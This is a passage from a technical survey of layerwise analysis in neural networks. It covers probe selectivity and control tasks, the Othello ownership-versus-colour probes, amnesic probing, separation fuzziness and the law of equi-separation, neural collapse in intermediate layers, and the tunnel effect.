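| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy is 0.6 points higher in layer 1, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher in layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify individual words more easily in layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings, and uses them to guess the tag. But selectivity is higher in layer 2 only because the probe scores lower there on the random tags. It scores lower on the real tags too. The comparison therefore undermines the case for layer 1, but it doesn't prove that layer 2 represents parts of speech more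 linearly.

Selectivity is better at exposing probes with too much capacity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags, almost the same as the linear probe, but it also scored 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. High selectivity makes it unlikely that word-by-word memorisation explains the whole score, but it does not rule out other shortcuts, such as using a word's position in the sentence.

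Critics have also questioned the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task gives a word like "love" a single tag, although real language uses it as both noun and verb, so the ideal solution is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the control score may not reflect the probe alone, because the representation may supply what the random task requires. The control score fell from 71.2% to 65.2% between ELMo's layers with the same type of probe, which supports this objection. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using the representation, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

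Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use selectivity to measure how readable 12 concepts are in two language models in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. Other tasks need different controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from a model's written reasoning, where a state's position in the chain partly predicts its label. Its control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position can't explain a probe's advantage over the control. Probes trained on the real labels beat the control by about 0.28 AUROC on average in one model and 0.26 in another.

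The untrained network in the table helps show how much of the score comes from training. Its probe reached 96.3% even though the network had learned nothing about how words combine, so the embeddings and random recurrent layers are enough for most of ELMo's accuracy. Judged by accuracy alone, without selectivity, layer 2 would seem to add almost nothing to this baseline. However, a trained network may reach the same score in a different way.

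### The same layer, two labels

A probe can pass all these checks and still mislead because of how the researcher defined the label. The clearest case is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal Othello moves from the sequence of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They then probed each layer for whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty.

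Linear probes had an error above 20% at every layer. Their error on an untrained copy of the network was 26.7% to 28.9%, so training seemed to have helped little. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error of 1.7% at layer 7. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda and colleagues probed the same network for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. Linear probes for mine and yours reached 99% accuracy at a middle layer, whereas those for black and white scored between 62% and 75%.

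The colour and ownership labels contain the same information, given whose turn it is. A stone is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. This is the XOR problem again, so a linear probe cannot combine ownership and turn into colour, even if it can read both. The score of 75% can be explained by empty squares, which make up about 53% of squares in the data of Li and colleagues. A probe that found all of these and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%.

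The choice of label changes the shape of the depth curve as well as its height. Accuracy for black and white labels stays between 74% and 75% from the second measured point to the last, while accuracy for mine and yours labels rises from 94.8% to above 99% over the same points. A researcher with only the first curve would conclude that the network's representation of the board doesn't change after the first layer.

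In the table that Nanda and colleagues published, the row for mine and yours probably starts one layer later than the row for black and white. The first column gives 90.9% accuracy for mine and yours but only 62.2% for black and white, and a single representation could hardly produce both results. A probe that classifies 90.9% of squares correctly must identify most of the empty ones, and identifying those would alone bring the black-and-white score well above 62%. Probes are still more accurate for mine and yours than for black and white, which never exceeds 75% at any layer.

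Training a nonlinear probe alongside the linear one can help detect this problem. A large gap in their performance shows that the layer contains the information in a form the linear probe cannot use, but it does not show which label would make it linear. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared the two probes in small networks on formal tasks. The nonlinear probe gained at most 0.75 points on average at the layers of main interest, but about 6 points at one early layer. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

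### Readable is not the same as used

Even a perfect curve would show only where a concept can be read from the representations, not where the network uses it. To test whether BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed that property from the model's representations in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier for the property, projected its directions out of the representation, and repeated this until no linear classifier did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words and compared this with its performance after removing the same number of random directions.

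Removing part-of-speech information from the final representation cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions cut it only to 90%. A linear probe could also detect where phrases begin, with 85% accuracy, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing the property harmed word prediction.

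How accurately probes read a property and how much the model relies on it can change differently with depth. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, removing part-of-speech information harmed its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. The method removes only what linear classifiers find, and later layers sometimes recover the property. Removing a single direction is an even weaker test. Elazar and colleagues had to remove at least 22 directions for phrase boundaries, which have only two labels.

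In the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues found a concept that a probe can read and the network also uses. When they added the probe's directions to the residual stream to change a stone's owner, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without the intervention. An accurate probe does not always find such a direction, and *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes without regularisation tend to pick directions that fail this kind of test. It recommends choosing the regularisation penalty by the effect of the intervention.

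### What a depth curve must report

Two depth curves are comparable only if both come with the following:

- the exact label and dataset, with the score of a classifier that sees only the words or other surface features;
- the tokens and the point in the block that the probe reads, and whether layer 0 means the embeddings;
- the width of each layer, the number of training labels, and how the penalty adjusts to activation scale;
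- the error at every layer, with its spread over seeds, and the data used to choose any "best" layer;
- the same curve for an untrained network and for a control task suited to the label.

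## Separation fuzziness and the law of equi-separation

Researchers can also track class separation through a network without probes, by comparing how widely the representations of each class scatter around their mean with how far apart the class means lie. This requires no fitted classifier, so the result does not depend on a probe's penalty or on how many labels it is trained on. The comparison can keep changing after the training images become perfectly separable, when a probe's accuracy on them can no longer rise. He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found that in many image classifiers one such measure shrinks by about the same factor at every layer.

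### Spread within and between classes

Take n inputs from K classes, nₖ of them in class k, and consider their representations at one layer. Write xₖᵢ for the representation of the i-th input in class k, x̄ₖ for the mean of that class and x̄ for the mean of all n representations. Two matrices record the spread:

SSw = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ (xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)(xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)ᵀ

SSb = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ (x̄ₖ − x̄)(x̄ₖ − x̄)ᵀ

A column vector times its own transpose is a square matrix with one row and one column for each dimension of the layer. SSw averages these matrices over the deviations of all representations from their class means, so it describes variation among inputs with the same label. SSb does the same for the deviations of the class means from the overall mean, weighted by class size, and describes the variation that distinguishes one label from another. The separation fuzziness combines the two:

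D = Tr(SSw SSb⁺)

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. D is larger when the classes are more spread out relative to the distances between their means.

SSb⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of SSb, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The means of K classes differ in at most K − 1 directions. With ten classes in a layer of 100 units, SSb is therefore zero in at least 91 directions and has no inverse. The pseudoinverse inverts SSb in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all others, so D does not measure spread within classes that is perpendicular to the differences between their means.

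With two classes of equal size, D becomes a simple ratio. Let m be half the distance between the class means, and s² the average variance within the classes along the line through both means. Then

D = s² / m²

If one class has the values 1 and 3 and the other has 7 and 9, m is 3, s² is 1 and D is 1/9. Multiplying all four values by 10 leaves D unchanged. So the growth of activations with depth, which can distort a probe with a fixed penalty, does not affect D as long as all directions grow equally.

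### The law in a network of 20 layers

Let D₀ be the fuzziness of the raw inputs and D_l that of their representations after l layers. He and Su's law of equi-separation states that

D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀

for some decay ratio ρ between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms gives log D_l ≈ log D₀ − l log(1/ρ), so a plot of log D against depth is a straight line.

In one of their networks, with 20 layers, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18% of the fuzziness that reached it. At that rate, D halves every ln 2 / ln(1/0.818) = 3.45 layers. The last layer only computes the class scores, which leaves 19 steps. Since 0.818¹⁹ is about 0.022, roughly 2% of the original fuzziness remained at the end. The steps are equal only on a logarithmic scale. In absolute terms, the first layer removed 18% of D₀ and the nineteenth only about 0.5%.

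The decay ratio ρ depends on the data, the architecture, the length of training and the depth of the network. If ρ stayed the same as layers were added, deeper networks would end with lower fuzziness, but He and Su found that their 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than their 8-layer ones. The 8-layer networks have only seven steps, so they need a ratio below 0.58 to finish below 2.2% of D₀. Final fuzziness was lowest at 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and 12 for CIFAR-10.

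### Why D does not measure linear separability

D can rise when classes become linearly separable. In the XOR example, both classes have mean (½,½) in the input, so SSb is the zero matrix. Its pseudoinverse is also zero, so D is 0, its best possible value, even though no line separates the classes. After the ReLU layer, one class is at (1,0) and the other is at (0,0) and (2,1), so a line can separate them. The class means are now (1,0) and (1,½), which differ only in the second coordinate. In that coordinate, m² is 1/16 and s² is 1/8, so D is 2.

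D is zero at the input only because of the convention for matrices without an inverse, and it would be very large if the two means differed even slightly. The value after the ReLU layer is not an artefact, and it shows that perfectly separable classes can have a high D. Here the second class extends diagonally past the first, so it spreads widely along the line between the means, even though another direction separates the two classes perfectly.

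D can also fall without any change in separability. Suppose one class has points at (0,1) and (2,1) and the other has points at (0,−1) and (−2,−1). The class means are (1,1) and (−1,−1), and SSw is diag(1,0), so all the spread within classes lies along the first axis. The line through the means is at 45° to that axis, so s² is ½, m² is 2 and D is 0.25. Multiplying the first coordinate of every point by 0.1 moves the means to (0.1,1) and (−0.1,−1). The line through them is then almost perpendicular to the spread, and D drops to about 0.0001. The horizontal axis separates the classes both before and after this change.

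An affine layer can do such a rescaling without an activation function. He and Su write that linear transformations leave D roughly unchanged, and conclude that the law depends on nonlinear activations. An invertible linear map is guaranteed to preserve D if SSb has an inverse, which requires more classes than dimensions. Their networks had 10 classes and usually 100 units per layer, so the example above could in principle occur in them.

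If the class means differ, a low D guarantees that some linear classifier has high accuracy on the points used to compute D. Take two classes of equal size and place a boundary halfway between their means, perpendicular to the line through them. A misclassified point must lie at least m from its own class mean along that line, so its squared deviation is at least m². The average squared deviation is s², so the share of misclassified points cannot exceed s²/m², which is D. A D of 0.05 therefore guarantees at least 95% accuracy. A high D gives no corresponding upper limit on accuracy, because it only rules out a good guarantee for this boundary.

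A related ratio comes closer to measuring separability. In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) divide the sum of squared deviations from the class means by the sum of squared deviations from the overall mean, then take the lowest value this ratio can reach under any linear map of the data. For the XOR points, the minimum is 1 at the input, the worst possible value. After the ReLU layer it is 0, because the map h₁ − 2h₂ sends each class to a single number. Invertible linear maps cannot change the minimum, just as they cannot change separability. But the minimum is still an average over points, so a few points on the wrong side of every possible boundary may hardly affect it.

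In trained networks too, class spread can fall without the classes becoming more linearly separable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 in which only the first three layers had activation functions. By the end of those three layers, linear probes fitted the training labels almost perfectly. The ratio Tr(SSw)/Tr(SSb), a simplified version of D, kept falling through the five linear layers that followed, even though a linear layer cannot make classes more linearly separable.

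The opposite can happen too. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied three kinds of sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear) in a language model and compared four measures of how compact the three groups of representations were and how far apart. It reports that all four were best at layer 18 and that the geometry worsened steadily afterwards, while the groups remained linearly separable up to layer 34.

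### The evidence for equal steps

He and Su ran most of their experiments on fully connected ReLU networks with 100 units per layer. For their main result, they trained networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They trained each depth separately with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with momentum, and Adam, for 600 epochs (passes through the data). In all nine networks, the correlation between log D and layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000.

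Such correlations are weaker evidence of equal steps than they appear, since any curve that falls steadily correlates strongly with depth. If log D falls as the square of the layer number over 19 steps, the last drop is 37 times the first, yet the correlation is still −0.965. Even with a correlation of −0.997, a smoothly bending curve can have a last drop about 1.75 times the first. The networks of He and Su therefore had fairly equal steps, but a correlation close to −1 does not rule out moderate differences between layers.

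He and Su also chose learning rates in a way that favoured the law. According to the supplement, they tried five rates for Adam and seven for each of the other optimisers, and kept the network with "the best equi-separation law". The nine correlations therefore show that ordinary training can produce nearly equal steps, but not how often it does. In a separate comparison of nine-layer networks, they present the law at three learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1.

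The equal steps emerge during training. Before training, D may increase with depth. In the early epochs, the layers near the input improve fastest, and those near the output catch up later. In a 20-layer network, the correlation had reached −0.996 by epoch 100. The decay ratio kept falling until the network converged, and the fuzziness of the last layer settled only after epoch 400. He and Su conclude that the law appears before neural collapse, the late state in which the last-layer representations of each class shrink to their mean.

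The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, on images of 32 × 32 pixels, and on Fashion-MNIST samples of up to 5,000 images. It also appeared when five classes had 500 training images each and the other five had only 100, although D then took considerably more layers to halve. He and Su also adapted two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG, to small images, and both approximately followed the law.

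An experiment with pretraining suggests that layers reduce D by roughly equal factors only when they are trained together. He and Su froze the first 10 layers of a trained 20-layer network and trained five new layers on top. The five new layers reduced D by roughly equal factors, but the curve of D across all 15 layers looked quite different from that of a 15-layer network trained from scratch.

In residual networks, D fell evenly from block to block but not from layer to layer. The same was true of DenseNet161, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block. Blocks are a natural unit in such networks, since a layer inside a block computes only part of what the block adds. But being free to count either layers or blocks also makes the law more likely to fit. In ResNet18, which is deeper than the other residual networks tested, the law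 was less clear even from block to block.

### Where the law fails

The law describes training data, though He and Su found a "fuzzy version" of it on test images. Since D measures how tightly a network clusters its training images, equal improvements in D from layer to layer do not imply equal gains in a probe's held-out accuracy. In ResNet-50, for example, held-out probe error fell unevenly across layers.

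The law also depends on batch normalisation. Without this rescaling step, He and Su had difficulty training their networks, and the law was often unclear even in those that trained well.

Convolutional networks followed the law less closely than fully connected ones. To study them in a simpler form, He and Su removed the pooling layers from a VGG network and gave every convolutional layer the same number of channels. The law then appeared only with a suitable number of channels, 64 for Fashion-MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They say the law required a delicate balance between depth, filter size, pooling and image size. They suggest that convolutional networks may need a different measure from D that accounts for the structure of their representations.

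The law did not appear in BERT. He and Su fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences, using 500 sentences per class, and computed D both for the first token and for the average over all tokens. Neither curve was straight. They write that this may be because the layers of a language model learn features of tokens rather than of whole sentences. The result concerns sentiment classes, whereas a later law for language models uses the error in predicting the next token.

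### Does an equal split make a network more robust?

He and Su offer an argument for why equal steps would be desirable. Let r₁, r₂, …, r_T be the factors by which the T successive layers multiply D. Their product R is the factor for the whole network. Now suppose that a small disturbance of the weights adds the same amount ε to every factor. The new product is

(r₁ + ε)(r₂ + ε)⋯(r_T + ε) ≈ R + εR(1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + ⋯ + 1/r_T)

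where the approximation leaves out terms in ε² and higher powers. The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean, so

1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + ⋯ + 1/r_T ≥ T × (1/R)^(1/T)

with equality only when all the factors are the same. Among all networks with the same overall reduction R, those with equal steps therefore change least.

For example, two layers can reduce D to 4% of its original value with factors of 0.2 and 0.2, or with 0.4 and 0.1. Adding 0.01 to each factor raises the result to 4.41% for the equal pair and 4.51% for the unequal pair.

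The advantage disappears if the disturbance is proportional to each factor. Multiplying every factor by 1 + ε turns R into R(1 + ε)ᵀ, whatever the individual factors are. Increasing each factor by 5% gives 0.0441 for both pairs in the example. If the disturbance εᵢ differs between layers but doesn't depend on the layer's factor, then by the same inequality the best split makes all the ratios εᵢ/rᵢ equal. Layers with larger disturbances should then do less of the separating.

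He and Su acknowledge that a uniform disturbance is unlikely in practice. They find it suggestive that the law depends on batch normalisation, which makes the layers more alike. The argument also treats the factors as independent, although changing one layer's weights changes the inputs, and therefore the factors, of every later layer.

Even if the assumption held, the proposition would not explain the law, because it compares finished networks and does not describe how training moves from one split to another. Training minimises a loss on the network's output, usually with a penalty on large weights, and the argument does not connect the loss or the penalty to the sensitivity of R. An explanation would have to be based on the training process.

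### Equal steps and test accuracy

He and Su also link the law to better performance on new data. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, and trained another in two stages. In the first stage they froze the last 10 layers and trained the first 10, and in the second they did the reverse. Both networks fitted the training images perfectly:

| | Standard training | Frozen training |
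|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.0021 | 0.0019 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation of log D with depth | −0.997 | −0.971 |
| Test accuracy | 23.85% | 19.67% |

The network with the more equal steps did better on the test images by about four percentage points. But besides making the steps unequal, freezing prevents the two halves of the network from adapting to each other, which alone could lower test accuracy, as greedy training did. Both accuracies are very low for CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, because the networks learned from only 1,000 images, reduced to a single colour channel and 10 × 10 pixels. He and Su report one accuracy for each procedure, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. They also mention that some networks perform well on test data without following the law, and that further tuning can restore the law with about the same or better accuracy.

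Shi, who had earlier reproduced results by He and Su, provides broader evidence with Pan and Dokmanić in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2025). They trained eight-layer networks on 2,560 MNIST images and plotted the logarithm of Tr(SSw)/Tr(SSb) against depth, averaging the results over 10 runs. They varied the randomness in training through the learning rate, batch size, data noise and dropout, which randomly switches off units. They also varied the activation function from linear to ReLU.

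The shape of the curve depended on both nonlinearity and noise. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the later layers did most of the separating. More noise made the steps equal, and with still more, the early layers did most of the separating. Shi and colleagues call the law "brittle" because equal steps are one point on this continuum. He and Su's selection of learning rates therefore matters more, since changing the learning rate can move a network along the continuum until its curve is straight.

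Across these MNIST experiments, the networks with the straightest curves usually had the highest test accuracy. In one set of single runs, accuracy was 91.93% at a low learning rate, where the later layers did most of the class separation; 92.52% at a medium rate, where all layers contributed nearly equally; and 89.99% at a high rate, where the early layers did most of it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments that varied the learning rate, however, the later layers did slightly more of the separation in the most accurate networks.

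Shi and colleagues also changed the curve of a single network during training. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST until it converged with most of the separation in its later layers. Adding 5% dropout then made the steps equal and raised test accuracy, while 30% dropout shifted separation to the early layers and lowered accuracy. This is better evidence than the frozen-training comparison, because the network's layers always trained together. It still does not show that equal steps cause better generalisation, because moderate dropout often improves test accuracy anyway and could have caused both changes separately.

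### Other measures and larger networks

Shi and colleagues found the same general patterns when they replaced batch normalisation with fixed scaling constants, although the curves were rougher and differed more between runs. Batch normalisation may therefore matter mainly because it stabilises training. On larger datasets, the curves were more likely to become wavy, with large and small steps alternating. In a 20-layer network, layers 14 to 18 did not separate the classes further and partly undid the earlier separation, although He and Su had obtained nearly straight lines at the same depth.

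The two research groups used different measures, which usually gave similar curves in ReLU networks. In the linear networks that Shi and colleagues examined, however, He and Su's D barely changed across layers, even where the simpler trace ratio did. Much of the theoretical work concerns the trace ratio in linear networks, and such proofs do not establish the law for D. In *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive that the trace ratio falls by an equal factor per layer, assuming that the inputs have a highly symmetric structure. When they trained linear networks on randomly sampled data, the ratio fell more slowly in the first layers before it followed the predicted factor.

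Wang, Gai and Zhang (2024), in *Progressive Feedforward Collapse of ResNet Training*, report that several measures of collapse fall from layer to layer in residual networks on various datasets. They model each representation as moving at constant speed along a straight line from the input to its final position. Such motion does not reduce the spread by the same factor at each layer, as the law of equi-separation would require. For example, if the deviations from a fixed class mean shrink from 1 to 0 in ten equal steps, the first step reduces their square by 19%, the ninth by 75% and the last by 100%.

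In larger networks, the layers' contributions differ more. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Are all layers created equal*, extended this kind of measurement to larger models and more complex datasets, both clean and noisy. They found that the deeper layers contributed most to the collapse of the classes, while in deeper models the middle layers contributed little. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) similarly found that in a trained transformer the Fisher ratio, which compares the spread between classes with the spread within them, was highest in the final blocks and peaked in block 12. Zhou and colleagues regard the middle layers of deep models as partly redundant, which they see as support for removing whole layers from a trained network (pruning).

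## Collapse of classes in intermediate layers, and layers that add no accuracy

The law of equi-separation describes how quickly separation fuzziness D falls from layer to layer, but not how the classes end up arranged. If training continues long enough, the classes in the last layer approach a particular arrangement called neural collapse. Earlier layers also approach it, though less closely, and some do so without making the classes easier to tell apart.

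### Four properties of the last layer

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image classifiers trained past the point where they classify every training image correctly. From that point, the training error stays at zero, but the loss keeps falling because it also depends on how confident the predictions are. Four properties emerged in this phase across three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven standard datasets.

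The properties concern the vector h that the network passes to its final linear step. For each class k of the K classes, this step computes the score wₖ·h + bₖ. Let x̄ₖ be the mean of h over the training inputs of class k, x̄ the overall mean, and uₖ = x̄ₖ − x̄ the centred class mean.

1. The spread within classes vanishes relative to the spread between them, so that D → 0 at this layer.
2. The centred means become equally long and equally spaced: for any two classes j and k, ‖uⱼ‖ − ‖uₖ‖ → 0 and cos(uⱼ, uₖ) → −1/(K−1).
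3. The weights line up with the means: Wᵀ/‖W‖ − U/‖U‖ → 0, where W has the rows wₖ, U has the columns uₖ, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
4. The network comes to choose the class with the nearest mean: argmaxₖ (wₖ·h + bₖ) → argminₖ ‖h − x̄ₖ‖.

The angle in the second property is the largest that can separate every pair of K vectors. If K vectors of length 1 all have cosine a with each other, their sum has squared length K + K(K−1)a. This cannot be negative, so a is at least −1/(K−1). At this angle, three class means form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and ten are about 96° apart. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF.

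The fourth property follows from the second and third. The squared distance from h to a class mean is

‖h − x̄ₖ‖² = ‖h − x̄‖² − 2uₖ·(h − x̄) + ‖uₖ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last when the centred means have equal length. The nearest mean then belongs to the class with the largest uₖ·(h − x̄). The network predicts the same class if wₖ is proportional to uₖ and the offsets are equal across classes.

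### Collapse is stronger than linear separability

Full collapse makes every class linearly separable from all the others together. If the centred class means uₖ are scaled to length 1, then uₖ·(h − x̄) equals 1 for every input of class k and −1/(K−1) for every other input, so any threshold between these two values defines a hyperplane that separates class k from the rest. The even spacing of the means matters because if three classes each shrank to a point but the points lay on a line, no hyperplane could separate the middle class from the other two.

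Classes can be linearly separable without having collapsed. Suppose one class has the values 0 and 10 and the other has 11 and 13. A threshold at 10.5 separates them, although neither class has shrunk to a point. The class means are 5 and 12, so a rule that assigns each value to the class with the nearest mean misclassifies 10. This nearest-mean rule is a linear classifier, because the squared distance from a representation h to each class mean contains the same ‖h‖² term, which cancels when the distances are compared. The classes are therefore linearly separable at any layer where the rule makes no errors.

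Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, proposed a simpler measure of the first property, the class-distance normalised variance. For two classes it is

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖x̄₁ − x̄₂‖²)

where Var is the mean squared distance of a class's representations from their own mean. With more classes, one averages V over all pairs. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) recommends V as a cheap alternative, since it requires no pseudoinverse.

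V also includes spread perpendicular to the differences between the class means, which D leaves out. For two classes of equal size, D is at most 4V. If V is 0.01, then D is at most 0.04, which guarantees a linear accuracy of at least 96%.

### How far back collapse reaches

Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, applied the fourth property to earlier layers. For each layer, they computed the share of inputs for which the class with the nearest mean differs from the network's final prediction. They trained ResNet18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and STL-10 (a small set of photographs in ten classes). They also fine-tuned BERT on four sentence-classification tasks.

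Ben-Shaul and Dekel report that the disagreement falls from layer to layer, and that at each layer it continues to fall during training after the training error reaches zero. They found this pattern in BERT too, where He and Su did not find that log D falls linearly across layers. The two findings are compatible, because a measure can improve at every layer without improving by the same factor each time.

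*On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) uses the same idea to measure how many layers a network needs. The effective depth of a trained network is the first layer at which the nearest-mean rule misclassifies at most a share ε of the training inputs. The minimal depth is the smallest number of layers with which some choice of weights can achieve this. A trained network's effective depth may be greater than the minimal depth.

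The experiments used convolutional networks of many depths, with 400 channels per layer, trained on CIFAR-10. In every network with at least eight hidden layers, the nearest-mean rule correctly classified about 100% of the training images from the eighth layer on. Adding layers hardly changed the effective depth on CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

The effective depth increased when the researchers replaced some training labels with random ones. For ε = 0.01, a ten-layer network trained on MNIST had an effective depth of 5 with correct labels and 10 with 2% of them corrupted. On CIFAR-10, corrupting 10% or 25% of the labels increased the effective depth by one layer, for ε = 0.02. The representation just before the output still became separable by nearest class mean. Collapse at the last layer is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything general, though the depth at which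 collapse begins may provide some.

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul use a network's effective depth to bound its test error. They guess an error rate p and ask how deep a network would have to be to fit the training data plus a second dataset in which a share p of the labels is random. If the trained network has a smaller effective depth than that, its test error is unlikely to be much above p. They assume that the network's mistakes are spread evenly over inputs and classes.

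The bound on test error was 10% for MNIST, where the true error was 0.75%, and 20% for Fashion-MNIST, where the true error was 10%. Several traditional bounds for the same networks exceed 390,000%, although an error rate cannot exceed 100%. However, the bounds of 10% and 20% are just the researchers' guesses. When they guessed 5% for MNIST, the bound was 105%, which rules out no possible error rate.

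Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, looked for all four properties in earlier layers. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They counted a layer as collapsed if the spread within classes was less than about 20% of the total spread, a much weaker requirement than D → 0. For two classes of equal size, a layer at that threshold has a V of 0.0625 and is guaranteed a linear accuracy of only 75%.

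In each network, the spread within classes fell below the threshold at some layer and stayed below it in all later layers. In these layers, the nearest-mean rule gave the same classifications as the network. The class means were closest to a simplex ETF near the output and less close in earlier collapsed layers, especially in convolutional networks. The weights of the collapsed layers acted mainly along the directions in which the class means differed. In the ResNets, this alignment was strongest just before a residual connection.

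Rangamani and colleagues also tested whether the collapsed layers need to be trained. They fixed the weights of the upper layers of a ten-layer network to simplex ETFs and trained only the layers below. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not lower accuracy on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, but fixing any of layers 2 to 6 did.

*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) extends the finding to networks that predict numbers rather than classes. Collapse again begins before the last layer, and in the collapsed layers the representations lie in a subspace with as many dimensions as the target.

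### Do the first layers do nearly all the work?

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, reported a result that seems to contradict the law of equi-separation, under which every layer contributes equally to separating the classes. They trained a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that almost all the reduction in within-class variance took place in the shallower layers.

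Parker and colleagues measured D divided by the number of classes, so the choice of measure cannot explain the difference. Most of it comes from what counts as a share. The law's steps are equal only as ratios, so most of the absolute drop comes early, as in He and Su's 20-layer network (ρ = 0.818):

| | D at the start | D at the end | Factor | Share of the total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 9 steps | 1.000 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 85% |
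| Last 10 steps | 0.164 | 0.022 | 0.134 | 15% |

The later steps together reduce D by a larger factor than the earlier ones, but on a linear scale they look like a plateau. The effect is even stronger in a shallow network. If D halves at each of six steps, the first three account for 89% of the total drop.

This removes the contradiction in principle, but it does not prove that the networks of Parker and colleagues followed the law. Parker and colleagues describe the early decline as linear, which means that D drops by the same amount at each layer. Under a constant ratio, each drop would be smaller than the one before. If D falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the factors are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.67, so each layer reduces D by a larger proportion than the last. A true plateau, with D constant from layer to layer, would also break the law, as the noisiest networks of Shi and colleagues did.

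Other measurements by Parker and colleagues show that the later layers were still changing how the classes were represented. The angles between class means kept moving towards those of a simplex ETF through the full depth of the networks. Agreement between the nearest-mean rule and the final prediction also levelled off later than within-class variance did. This agreement was complete well before the output on MNIST and SVHN, but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 was also an exception in that training did not clearly reduce within-class variance.

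### The tunnel

If the later layers mostly tighten classes that are already separate, probe accuracy should stop rising before the last layer. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues found this in very deep classifiers (*The Tunnel Effect*, 2023). They divide such a network into an extractor, whose layers make the classes linearly separable, and a tunnel, whose layers compress the extractor's representations and add almost no accuracy.

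The tunnel starts at the first layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, which is found by fitting a probe to every layer. A second search uses a threshold of 98%. One of the datasets, CINIC-10, adds downsized ImageNet images to the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

| Network | Dataset | Tunnel starts at (95%) | Tunnel starts at (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
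| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 | layer 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 | layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 | layer 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | layer 17 | layer 17 |

The tunnel takes up more than half of VGG-19 but only 15% of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold by three points moves the start of the tunnel by nine layers. Accuracy there climbs slowly over many layers, so the boundary between extractor and tunnel is partly a convention.

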